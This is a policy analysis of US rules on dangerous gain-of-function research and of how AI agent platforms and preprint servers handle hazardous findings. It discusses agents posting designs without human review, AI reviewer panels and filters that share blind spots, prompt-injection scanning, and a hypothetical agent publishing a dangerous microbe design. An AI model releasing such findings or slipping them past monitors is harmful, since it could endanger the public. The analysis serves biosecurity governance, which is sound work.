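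Another category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. An agency can fund this work only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it is not DGOF research. The distinction matters because a "substantial risk" of an outcome leads to a ban, while a potential for one leads to a review. The government explained potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, but it gave no figure for either threshold, so two honest reviewers could easily disagree about the same project.

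An investigator who attests in writing to her project's status must consider informational risks as well as biological and physical ones. If an agency is interested in funding a project that may be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the investigator and her university's review committee (the "institutional review entity") must include a risk-reduction plan in their full assessment. The plan must change the experiments so that they are no longer DGOF research, and using a safer laboratory does not meet this requirement.

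The assessment then goes to the independent review body, which has 90 days to review it, or 30 if the case is urgent. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and include specialists in security, law enforcement and ethics as well as biology. The new body partly meets Susan Ehrlich's call for a commission independent of the funding agencies, but those agencies still set it up and make the final decision.

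Most researchers will attest that their work is not DGOF research. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, but it could audit none and still comply. Audits matter because the process depends on investigators recognising a danger in their own work. Universities will have to train their researchers every year, which may help them do so.

Investigators who attest falsely or fail to recognise unexpected DGOF research can face penalties, including up to five years without federal life-science funding. Agencies should also write grant terms that make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a knowingly false attestation could lead to a fraud case.

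The policy partly closes the gap that the Boston University study exposed. A university that takes federal life-science money must now also look for DGOF and potential DGOF research among its privately funded projects, and report what it finds to its main federal funder each year. The university does not have to stop that research, though the government strongly encourages it to. The government acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law.

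### The passage on computational research

The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", even if scientists use the research "to design novel forms of biological agents".

Computational work is only partly exempt. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so a computational biologist with a federal grant must still evaluate her project and attest to the result. She would probably attest that it was not DGOF research, because the definition requires work "with a biological agent" and a computer file is not one. If she later sought funding to make the organism she had designed, the full process would apply.

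The exception for entities of concern depends on who takes part in the research, regardless of how dangerous the design is. These entities are countries, institutions and people that the government considers a security risk. The rule may protect American research from foreign rivals, but it is a poor filter for dangerous findings. A harmless protein model could lose federal funding because a listed foreign laboratory helped build it, while an American team could keep its funding after designing something hazardous.

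There are reasons to treat a design more leniently than a live virus. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has practical value. Many designs may not work, and a broad ban would stop a lot of useful research. The administration also wants more AI in science, and Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up discovery with AI in biotechnology and other priority fields. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, rather than ban computational work.

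The government recognised that information can itself be a hazard, but it left research that produces only information largely unrestricted. The case for this leniency is weaker once a designer publishes, because someone else can then make and test the design, and may not need a federal grant to do so. The gap matters little for now if most designs fail in the laboratory. But if AI models become good enough that most designs work, a published file could contain the hardest part of the project.

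### The passage on publication

Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly than usual, but neither step is required. This passage requires disclosure from authors only when a journal asks them to identify such work in their cover letters. They must then describe the precautions they took, any conditions the funder put on sharing information, and whether their university committee reviewed the work.

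The government can do more through grants, by making warnings to publishers and limits on sharing a condition of funding. Universities must also "avoid public release of information compromising national security". It is unclear whether this covers scientific findings or only records such as committee reports. On its page about the policy, the U.S. Government listed "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among its aims, but said it did not intend to impede publication.

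These rules work best for dangers that someone foresaw. If a federally funded team gets a hazardous result by surprise, the investigator must stop the work and report the result, but the policy has no procedure for deciding whether to publish it, redact it or share it with a few approved people. The H5N1 manuscripts raised this same problem. A ban on funding should make such manuscripts rarer, but the officials who receive the next one will have little more guidance than the NSABB had.

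### A test case: an agent without a grant

Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio rents computing power and sets an AI agent to work on an open question in microbiology. The agent designs a microbe more dangerous than its natural relatives and posts a write-up of the design on an open platform. Nobody makes the microbe. The hobbyist has no federal grant or university affiliation.

The policy applies to investigators who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, institutions that receive them, and the agencies that provide them. A hobbyist's operation might count as a "research institution", since the definition includes sole proprietorships and any other legal entity that conducts life-science research. But only institutions with federal funding have to comply. The government encourages the others to adopt similar oversight.

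No one has to make the attestation in this case, because it is due before an investigator submits a proposal for federal funding and there is no proposal. The hobbyist is also not a principal investigator, which the policy defines as someone seeking or receiving federal research money. An agent is very unlikely to qualify as one either.

No one has to review the hobbyist's design either. The hobbyist has no institutional committee. The independent review body receives only projects that an agency is considering for funding, and its auditors can sample only attestations researchers have made.

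The duty to report within 24 hours applies to federally funded investigators, so a hobbyist who is alarmed by a post does not have to tell anyone. The policy also does not identify an office to receive voluntary reports.

The platform might count as a "publication outlet", which the policy does not define. If it does, the policy recommends that its owners consider a review procedure but does not require them to. The penalties would do little to deter the hobbyist, who has no grant to lose and may never want one. The new monitoring group might notice the post, but the policy gives it no power to have the post taken down.

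The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers only certain agents and toxins. Posting unclassified results openly can exempt them from the Commerce Department's export controls.

The answer changes a little if the hobbyist works at a university with federal funding and runs the agent on the university's computers. The university must look for privately funded DGOF research, but a design on its own probably does not meet the definition of DGOF research. Even if it did, the university would have to report it only in an annual return, perhaps months after the agent posted the design.

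The policy has more force if the agent is part of a federally funded project. The investigator must then evaluate the work continuously, including whatever the agent produces. That may be difficult if the agent works through the night and posts its results before she arrives. She would also have to name everyone who makes a substantive contribution to the project, paid or not, so that the funder can check for foreign individuals and institutions of concern. If her agent builds on posts by other operators' agents, she may not know who those operators are. The policy was not written for this situation, and it is unclear whether she would have to find out.

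Finally, another laboratory might see the post and decide to make the microbe. If it applied for a federal grant, the policy would apply in full, and the agency would have to refuse the grant if the work met the definition of DGOF research. The policy would not stop a laboratory with no federal funding, although controls on ordering synthetic DNA might still apply.

### Too broad and too loose

Critics have mostly focused on grant-funded laboratory work. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy defines prohibited research too broadly. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM said that shutting that research down would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said the country should invest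 in facilities and training to make the work safe. The policy largely rules out that approach, because safer facilities do not make a prohibited experiment eligible for funding.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The wording alone cannot prove that intention, but the rules could plausibly have that effect. Scientists complained that they could not tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules, 虎嗅网 reported. An investigator who could lose five years of funding may avoid the area. The tuberculosis projects also suggest that a broad definition can cover work with little pandemic risk, because drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes and scientists who study it often have to grow resistant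 bacteria.

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Reardon that the ways agencies might implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports his concern. A strict agency could treat almost any study of drug resistance as capable of serious harm to society, while a lenient one could accept an investigator's assurance that the harm was unlikely. A lenient agency could also decide that a possible vaccine outweighed the harm, since the policy allows reviewers to weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures. Lipsitch had praised the 2024 policy for being specific, and its replacement gives agencies much more room for interpretation.

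### The missing guidance

Agencies are supposed to reduce that leeway by issuing implementation guidance, but the policy gives two deadlines for doing so. Its opening section allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027, while a later section allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026. The NIH notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, as does *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies. If agencies take the longer period, universities could receive their instructions on the day their review committees are due.

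In early September the NIH was still telling researchers on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that projects it had flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. The Congressional Research Service updated its brief on 16 November, the day before the shorter deadline, and mentioned no agency guidance. It is unclear whether any agency met that deadline, or whether the independent review body, due by mid-October, was in place. The paused projects cannot resume until both the guidance and the review body exist.

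In August, the NIH published a separate draft policy on biosafety, the safe handling of biohazards. According to a table of the proposed changes (NIH, 2026), it would apply to NIH-supported institutions doing biomedical research in laboratories, so it would not cover the hobbyist's agent either.

### Rules outside the United States

An operator can run an agent from almost anywhere, and many countries have less oversight than the United States. The WHO published a framework for governing dual-use research in 2022, but governments are free to ignore it. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) took the framework as a reminder that many countries still lacked both awareness of the problem and institutions to deal with it. Four years later, *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) described oversight as still "overwhelmingly national and fragmented". Countries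 were then negotiating a system for sharing pathogens at the WHO, but had not yet worked out its language on biosecurity. Unlike the American policy, the Dutch export rule that held up Fouchier's paper applied to the information itself, whoever had paid for the research. In principle, a government could use such a rule against an operator with no grant, but officials would first have to learn who the operator was, and by then the agent might already have posted the design.

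## AI agents that research and post on open platforms

Several websites already host AI agents that publish research, and on some, agents run by different operators divide the work and test each other's claims. Judging by their publications, the developers of these sites have thought hard about false results and fake accounts, but very little about true results that are dangerous.

### ClawdLab and Beach.Science

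Both platforms grew out of OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer with whichever AI model the user chooses. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. Two months later Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a site where agents can post but people can only read. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.5 million agents registered there within 72 hours. Security researchers at Wiz then found that only about 17,000 people owned the agents, and one researcher showed that a single agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts.

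Moltbook is a social network, not a research platform. In one early sample, almost a fifth of the content was cryptocurrency activity. It matters here because of its scale and because its agents ranked posts by popularity, which pushed cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos to the top. Weidener and colleagues built ClawdLab and Beach.Science partly in response. They work for or with two companies, Molecule and Bio.xyz, so theirs is a developer's account of the platforms.

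ClawdLab organises agents into laboratories. Any person or agent can propose a research question on a public forum, and when a question attracts enough interest, someone can claim it and open a laboratory to study it. The person who registers an agent supplies a file describing its character, such as its reasoning style and appetite for risk. Each agent takes one of five roles. A principal investigator plans the work, a scout reads the literature, an analyst runs computations, a critic looks for faults and a synthesizer writes up the results. Each agent picks its own tasks, checking every 45 to 90 seconds for new work that suits its role.

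When an agent finishes a task, any member of the laboratory can file a critique, which the members must resolve before they vote. Only the principal investigator, itself an agent, can call the vote. It is supposed to check the result first with an outside tool, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs or one that predicts protein structures. A majority then accepts or rejects the result, if enough members take part.

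These checks are a sensible way to find out whether a claim is true, but a true hazardous finding would pass them all, and anyone who wanted to misuse it would then have more reason to trust it. The vote also doesn't control release, because results are visible before anyone votes on them. People can watch everything that happens in a laboratory, and the platform keeps task results, critiques and votes in a public log.

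The developers demonstrated ClawdLab with a laboratory that looked for errors in protein databases. A synthesizer agent joined, picked a task, summarized the evidence and posted its conclusions within five minutes, with no human involved. As of February 2026, only the developers' own agents worked on ClawdLab, and the developers acknowledged that they had not tested its rules on outsiders.

Beach.Science, which its makers also call Science Beach, has outside users and far fewer rules. An operator tells an OpenClaw agent to install a starter pack of skills, and the agent can then post hypotheses, comment on other agents' posts and run analyses on them. Roles are only optional templates. In February the site had 52 agents and 924 hypotheses. *Science Beach Virtual Lab Updates* (2026), AlphaGrowth's transcript of a talk by the developers, reports that by 18 March it had 608 agents, 2,300 hypotheses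 and 11,000 comments, from almost 150 people.

One speaker showed how his agent produces a post. He asked it for a research question that would lead to a testable peptide, a short chain of the building blocks that make up proteins. The agent did the scientific reasoning, though he had to prod it to keep going. Once it had a hypothesis, he told it to post. Another agent and a human scientist then commented, and the first agent incorporated their comments into a next step. The speaker's approval was the only review before publication, and an operator can set up an agent to post without asking.

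### Rewards and laboratory bounties

Running an agent costs money, so the developers of Beach.Science plan to reward agents for good work with computing time. They would score contributions on rigour, novelty, reproducibility and usefulness to other agents. They had not deployed the system by February and were still working on it in March. A finding would not lose points for being dangerous, so a hazardous finding that was novel, reproducible and built on by many other agents could score very well.

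Agents can also have wallets. Molecule's *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum* describes an agent that pays another AI system for literature searches, posts the resulting hypothesis and collects a reward if the work succeeds. The laboratory bounties work similarly. The scoring system picks out promising hypotheses, the company offers money for testing one, and a laboratory scientist accepts the offer, runs the experiment and submits the results.

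A bounty adds two control points that a post without one lacks, because someone has to decide to pay for the experiment and someone else has to agree to do it. The developers hoped to automate much of this. In March they were preparing to send peptide designs to contract laboratories, and they expected agents to order experiments directly within weeks. Each design first had to pass eight computational checks. One covered toxicity, but it tested whether a drug would be safe for patients, not whether someone could misuse it.

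Molecule says it wants the cost of a wrong hypothesis to be so low that "taking the shot is always worth it". That is reasonable for wrong hypotheses, but the danger comes from the ones that turn out to be right.

The company also offers encrypted data rooms, where an agent or a scientist can store a finding and choose who sees it. The rooms are meant to protect inventions before they are patented, but they could also hold hazardous details for managed access. Someone would still have to decide who can see those details.

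### EinsteinArena, AutoScientists and Station

EinsteinArena has the strongest results so far. Researchers at Together AI and Stanford University opened it in March 2026. It hosts mathematical problems, each with a public program that can score any answer, a leaderboard and a discussion board. Any agent can download the best solutions and try to improve on them. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that by May, agents had set 11 records, each better than any earlier result by people or AI.

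An agent must solve a small computing puzzle to join, so registering many agents takes a lot of computing power. Operators do not have to identify themselves. Bianchi and colleagues chose this to encourage participation, and it does no harm for geometry problems. On a biology platform, it would prevent anyone from contacting the person behind a worrying post or checking whether that person should receive withheld details.

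*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that usually has nine agents, three that propose computational experiments and six that run them. There is no central planner. The agents post proposals to a shared forum, criticise them before using computing time on them, and form or dissolve teams as results come in. They also keep a list of failed directions that every team can read. In one test, the system found a better way to predict how the coronavirus spike protein binds to its human receptor. Such predictions could help people design drugs and vaccines, but a biosecurity reviewer would also want to see results on this subject.

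Station is a simulated research community, typically of six agents, which choose their own research directions and publish papers in an internal archive. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the agents the main research questions from three recent papers on AI and the materials needed to study them, but withheld the results and cut off internet access. On average, the agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings. If that holds in other fields, hiding a result achieves less when the research question is widely known. However, the agents could study these questions about AI models by computation alone, and they recovered only about 42% of the findings on the task that gave them the most freedom.

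### Archives for papers by agents

Most established journals and conferences do not accept an AI as an author, so developers have built archives that do. The least demanding is clawXiv, a preprint server for AI agents. The user martinreviewer3 posted its instructions in a directory as *clawXiv API*. An agent asks its human what to call itself, then registers with that name and a short description of its interests. It may then submit one paper every 30 minutes, in categories that include cryptography and security. The instructions list the errors that can block a submission, such as a missing title, an invalid category or a file that won't compile, but none concerns the paper's content.

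An agent can update its paper at any time, and the new version replaces the old one with no version history. This would let an operator remove a hazardous passage quickly. But other agents can download the full source files of any paper, so copies of the passage might remain elsewhere. The site would also have no record of what had leaked.

aiXiv does review papers before it publishes them. In the design that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out in *aiXiv*, a panel of AI reviewers assesses each submission for novelty, soundness, clarity, feasibility and potential impact, and the archive accepts it if three out of five vote in favour. A separate system scans for prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that try to trick an AI reviewer into giving a good review. Misuse is not among the criteria. A workable design for something dangerous might even do well on novelty, feasibility and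 impact.

A newer archive, *AiraXiv* (2026), lets an agent submit a paper, read AI reviews of it, post comments and upload a revised version through one interface. An agent could revise a paper several times this way without a person reading any version.

### Who could delete a post

Developers often call these systems decentralised, meaning that no central program directs the agents. Each system still runs on computers that some person or organisation controls.

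| System | Who operates the agents | Who chooses the research | Who could delete a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawdLab | The developers, as of February 2026 | An agent leading each laboratory | The developers |
| Beach.Science | Many people | Each agent or its operator | The developers, except perhaps for blockchain records |
| EinsteinArena | Many people, whom the site does not identify | Agents, from a fixed list of problems | The developers |
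| AutoScientists | One research team | The agents together | The same team |
| Station | One research team | Each agent, with a supervisor agent limiting changes of direction | The same team |
| clawXiv | Anyone who registers an agent | Each agent or its operator | Whoever hosts the site |
| aiXiv | Anyone, in the published design | Each agent or its operator | Whoever hosts the site |

In both AutoScientists and Station, a single team operates all the agents and can read everything before releasing it, so these systems are more like a conventional laboratory than a full agent network. Beach.Science, EinsteinArena and the archives are more open, but each still has a host who could remove a post, close an account or hold submissions for review. However, the host usually sees a finding at the same time as everyone else.

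The host's power is limited in two ways. Some Beach.Science posts also create a record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that no single owner can easily change it. If the record contains the finding and not just a timestamp, the host probably can't remove it. The developers of ClawdLab, Beach.Science and EinsteinArena have also published their source code, so if a host screened posts strictly, dissatisfied operators could set up a copy of the site without the screening.

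### What the platforms say about hazardous findings

EinsteinArena comes closest to having a hazard check. It screens discussion posts before they become public, using a filter based on Llama Guard, an AI model that looks for unsafe content in conversations between people and chatbots. Bianchi and colleagues mention the filter in one sentence and do not present it as a check for dual-use findings. A model made to catch harmful chat may not recognise a hazardous result in technical language.

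Weidener and colleagues discuss the platform's security at length. They plan digital signatures to show who made a claim, traps to detect plagiarism, a defence against prompt injection and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. The monitor is meant to catch abuse of the site, but it would also detect an agent that suddenly changed fields, which might sometimes be useful. Neither they nor Molecule mentions screening for hazardous findings, and the clawXiv instructions contain no rule about them.

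A host might still delete an alarming post even without a written policy, and the company that made an agent's model may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The developers also had more pressing problems, since early agents drifted off topic and crashed. But an operator who wanted to follow the rules would find no definition of a hazardous finding and no address to report one to.

### No manuscript to review

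A conventional laboratory keeps its notes private until someone writes a manuscript, so its researchers have months to notice a problem. The NSABB received two finished H5N1 papers and took about six weeks to agree on its advice. On an open platform, agents publish the notes themselves. Bianchi and colleagues encourage agents to post constructions that don't work yet, explanations of why they tried something and warnings about methods that failed. These posts save other agents a great deal of time. If the subject were hazardous, they would help an attacker in the same way, because a list of failed methods narrows the search for what works.

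Copies can also spread quickly. An agent that checks for new material every 90 seconds may download a post before a human moderator has finished reading it, and deleting the original will not delete the copy. It is unclear how often this happens. A study of Moltbook that Weidener and colleagues reviewed found that most comments never got a reply, but the replies that did come arrived within seconds. A hazardous post might therefore sit unread for weeks or reach other agents almost immediately, and the host could not tell which.

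Some agents on Moltbook objected to risky posts. Another study in the same review found that posts urging others to act were more likely to draw replies that enforced norms. These replies may simply have reflected the models' safety training, and they came after the post was public.

### Harmless pieces and a hazardous whole

The best-known record on EinsteinArena, for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, shows how several agents can produce a result that none of them had alone. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the exact number in 11 dimensions, but before EinsteinArena the largest known arrangement had 593 spheres.

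One operator's agents posted an almost valid arrangement of 594 spheres, in which some spheres overlapped slightly. An agent called KawaiiCorgi started from that arrangement and used a different method to make the overlaps extremely small. It then noticed that many of the measurements were close to whole numbers and rounded them, which produced a valid arrangement. Agents later extended the method to 604 spheres.

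Geometry of this kind is harmless, but the same process could produce a hazardous finding. One agent might post a general observation about a microbe, another a computational method, and a third a table of measurements, each useful and unremarkable. A reviewer who read the posts one at a time would be right to approve all three. The hazard would appear only when a fourth agent combined them, or when a reader did so without posting the result.

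Ron Fouchier combined public techniques in his H5N1 work, but he did it himself and wrote a manuscript that officials could hold back. In an agent network, the contributors may be strangers who never learn how their work was combined, and the whole finding may not appear in any one document. Redaction is hard in that case because the sensitive part is the connection between posts, not a passage in any of them.

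The unreliability of biological predictions gives some protection for now. In the March talk, a Molecule scientist cited research in which only about 30% of hypotheses proved accurate without laboratory testing. If a finding depended on three such hypotheses, each with an independent 30% chance of being right, all three would be right less than 3% of the time. EinsteinArena's agents could build on each other's work so fast because a program immediately checked whether each answer was valid. Cheap, automated laboratory tests would give biology something closer to that immediate feedback, so the developers' plans to connect agents with laboratories would make both useful and hazardous combinations more likely.

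### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several well-meaning agents make the same hazardous discovery, and each must decide for itself whether to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that in situations like this someone will act more often than is best for everyone. They called this the unilateralist's curse. The outcome depends on the agent most inclined to publish, which is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the harm.

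Armstrong (2016) opens his *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the related "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner is the bidder who valued the item most, and so may well have paid too much.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that one agent wrongly releases a finding that it should have held back. The probability that it correctly holds the finding back is then 1 − *p*. If *n* agents decide independently, the probability that all of them hold it back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The finding gets out in every other case, so:

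probability of release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each agent has a 1% chance of releasing the finding (*p* = 1%), the probability that at least one releases it is 9.6% with 10 agents, passes 50% at 69, and reaches 63% at 100. A 1% error rate is therefore poor for a large network, though it would be excellent for a single journal editor. To reduce the risk for 100 agents to 1%, each would have to make this mistake only about once in 10,000 cases.

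In the formula, *n* is the number of agents that have the finding, so it is usually much smaller than the number of accounts on a platform. If one agent discovers something that no other agent could, *n* is 1. But rediscovery may be common. When Du and Chung gave Station two questions with no published answer to aim for, some of the agents' findings closely matched papers that human researchers released after the models' training data ended. *n* also grows when an agent shares a finding privately, because every recipient can then release it.

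Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage anyone from acting alone in such cases. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone is a problem, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something.

The critics have a good argument. If 10 agents each independently have a 50% chance of wrongly suppressing a useful finding, the chance that all 10 suppress it is about one in a thousand. Letting each agent decide alone whether to post can release a hazardous finding, but it also protects useful findings from excessive caution, and most findings are useful. Requiring agents to seek agreement before every post would therefore be a mistake. The case for requiring it is strong only where publishing could do far more harm than waiting, as the NSABB thought of the H5N1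 papers in 2011.

### Many agents, one model

The calculation also assumes that the agents judge independently, and many don't. All the agents in AutoScientists' main experiments ran on the same AI model. Operators can give their agents different instructions and tools, but agents that share a model probably share some of its blind spots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such agents may fail together, but notes that evidence from systems in real use is still limited.

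Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how closely the errors match by having a language model repeatedly extract information from invented documents, using more than 20,000 calls. The errors of repeated runs had a correlation of 0.72, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* reports is worth only about *n* / [1 + *r*(*n* − 1)] independent reports, or about 1.4 for 100 runs at 0.72. Someone who treated the runs as independent would be far too confident. Ranges calculated that way from 32 reports on the same evidence contained the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single report.

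These were errors in reading documents, so the figure may not carry over to judgements about hazards. The formula for averages also doesn't apply to release, since one agent is enough to publish. To see the effect on the unilateralist's curse, suppose that 100 agents run on five models, that agents with the same model always decide alike, and that the models err independently. The agents then make only five separate judgements, and with *p* at 1% the probability of release falls from 63% to 4.9%. If all 100 agents ran on one model, it would be 1%. Real networks probably fall between these figures and 63%.

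Shared models weaken the unilateralist's curse, which makes hazardous findings more likely to stay unpublished. A company could also improve the judgement of thousands of agents at once by improving the model they share, at least for operators who use the new version.

Shared models also weaken review. Suppose a panel like aiXiv's, where three out of five reviewers must accept a paper, did check for hazards. If each reviewer missed a given hazard 10% of the time and they erred independently, the panel would let it through in fewer than 1% of cases. If all five were copies of one model and missed the same hazards, the figure would be 10%, the same as with a single reviewer. The author's agent might run on that model too, in which case it would be most likely to submit the hazards that the panel could not detect.

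ClawdLab's developers designed the platform so that a critic can run on a different model from the agent it criticises. They intended this to catch scientific errors, but it should also help catch hazards. It would help less if different models overlook the same dangers, which they might, because companies may train them on much of the same text and with similar ideas of what is harmful.

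## Screening preprints for hazardous content

Unlike the agent platforms, the preprint servers bioRxiv (for biology) and medRxiv (for health research) check every submission for danger before posting it. A nonprofit called openRxiv runs both servers. The checks are voluntary, since US policy asks even journals only to consider them. The servers receive few enough papers for people to look at each one and make the decisions. A busy network of AI agents would need AI models to do at least the first round of screening. In the main published test of such screening, the model's scores were not very reliable, and even a much better model would produce hundreds of false alarms for every hazardous post it caught.

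### How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers

bioRxiv (2022) described a process with two steps. Staff with scientific and editorial experience first check that a submission is complete and that it is a research paper with data, while software looks for plagiarism. A volunteer scientist who leads a research group then considers whether the paper is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Anyone with doubts can refer the paper to a content team, which can consult the server's founders or outside advisers. The process usually takes 24 to 48 hours.

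The volunteer screeners at medRxiv are clinicians and other health professionals. Staff also check for ethics approval, trial registration and details that might identify a patient, so screening usually takes two to four days, according to medRxiv (2022).

bioRxiv and medRxiv look for dual-use research as part of a broader check for harm. Richard Sever, who co-founded bioRxiv, listed six screening questions in slides for the NSABB that the NIH (2023) published. They begin with "Is it nonsense?" and end with "Is it dangerous?" openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), from October, sets out the current policy. Dedicated human experts screen possible dual-use research of concern, including computational work with biosecurity risks. Software helps, but staff make every decision and authors can appeal. The policy covers more computational research than the US government's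 policy, which does not cover most of it.

If a paper worries the screeners, they may return it to the authors with their concerns or decline it as "better disseminated after peer review". In 2022 bioRxiv was turning away about 5% of submissions for all reasons, including being the wrong type of paper. It did not say how many it turned away as dangerous.

Waiting for peer review makes most sense for claims that may be false. *Pandemic preprints*, which the servers' founders published in The BMJ in 2021, explains their approach during the covid-19 pandemic, when they were weighing fast sharing against public confusion. The two servers' examples of harm a year later also involved questionable claims, such as a paper disputing that tobacco causes cancer. Expert referees can catch a bad paper about tobacco, but they can't make a correct paper about enhancing a virus any safer, and confirming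 that its method works makes it more useful to an attacker. Sending such a paper to a journal does delay it and gives an editor a chance to stop it, although editors have hardly ever rejected a paper because it was hazardous.

Authors can also try another server. Smith and Sandbrink proposed that if one server flags a paper as potentially concerning, the others could agree not to post it until it has passed peer review, according to Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*. That seemed practical when there were only a few prominent servers, but it would be harder to arrange now that anyone can open an archive for agents. One such archive, GenRxiv, asks authors to check their work for accuracy, but its stated standards do not mention hazards.

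Preprint servers have to rely almost entirely on screening before posting, because they can do little about a paper afterwards. medRxiv tells authors that it does not remove papers, and it has made exceptions for legal or safety reasons only in "extremely rare cases". If an author withdraws a paper, readers can still open the original. By the time a paper is removed, search engines have indexed it, an outside archive has stored it, and anyone may have downloaded it in bulk, because medRxiv offers free machine access to everything it posts.

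Agents cannot submit papers to either server by themselves. openRxiv requires every author to be a verifiable person affiliated with an organisation that it can contact about misconduct. A person may submit work that an agent did, but must have reviewed it and contributed intellectually to its interpretation. The hobbyist in Ohio has no affiliation, so he or she could not post the agent's design on bioRxiv.

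These rules have kept the workload manageable so far. Sever told *Nature* that the two servers together were rejecting more than ten formulaic, possibly AI-written manuscripts a day (excerpted in infoDOCKET, 2025). In October 2026, openRxiv said it had not yet seen the "deluge" that other archives were experiencing.

### arXiv's rules on AI-generated papers

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has responded to the surge in AI-generated papers with rules about quality and volume. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported in May that arXiv would ban scientists for a year if they submitted papers with invented references or other obvious AI output. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold was "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". One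 example is a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv finds such papers through a detection program and reader complaints.

On 1 October arXiv also limited how many papers each person can submit. The cap is two a month and three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards it, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and had generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

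A hazardous paper with real references and correct results would break neither rule. The limit on submissions slows prolific authors, but one paper is enough to release a dangerous finding. arXiv's moderators could still refuse a paper that alarmed them, if they had time to notice the danger. According to Data & Society, moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, but AI-written papers can be so fluent that only careful reading shows them to be meaningless.

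arXiv's experience does offer some lessons for hazard screening. Sigurðsson said that detection tools have a short useful life, because AI tools change and users react to whatever arXiv does. A filter for hazards would probably age in the same way. Avasthi complained that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time human moderators have. Any platform where people make the final decision about hazards will face the same constraint.

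### The Sharma study

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could find dual-use content on bioRxiv using only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025.

A keyword filter first searched for the names of dangerous microbes, toxins and chemicals, along with technical and policy terms. The researchers took these from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. The filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%, and the researchers selected the 1,000 most recent for the next step.

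GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concerned DURC and three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, a category in the 2024 policy. The researchers wrote the other five, which they called governance criteria, to identify abstracts that disclose too much technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the scores. They flagged papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

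They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Thirteen reached it on all three types.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The researchers' instructions defined a score of 3 as partial direct evidence or clear indirect evidence, and even the choice of animal could count as indirect evidence. A flu study in ferrets could score points because ferret experiments often test whether a virus spreads through the air. Many of the 232 papers were probably ordinary public health research on frightening diseases. Sharma and colleagues wrote that they were not arguing that the papers were dangerous or their authors negligent.

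All 232 papers had passed bioRxiv's screening. The screeners may have missed a problem, or considered the paper and decided it was safe to post. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it includes none of the papers that bioRxiv refused, so it is weak evidence for the "blind spot" in its title. The researchers also wrote that bioRxiv had not meaningfully updated its policy since the rise of generative AI, but openRxiv has since published a policy that covers computational work.

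### How reliable the scores were

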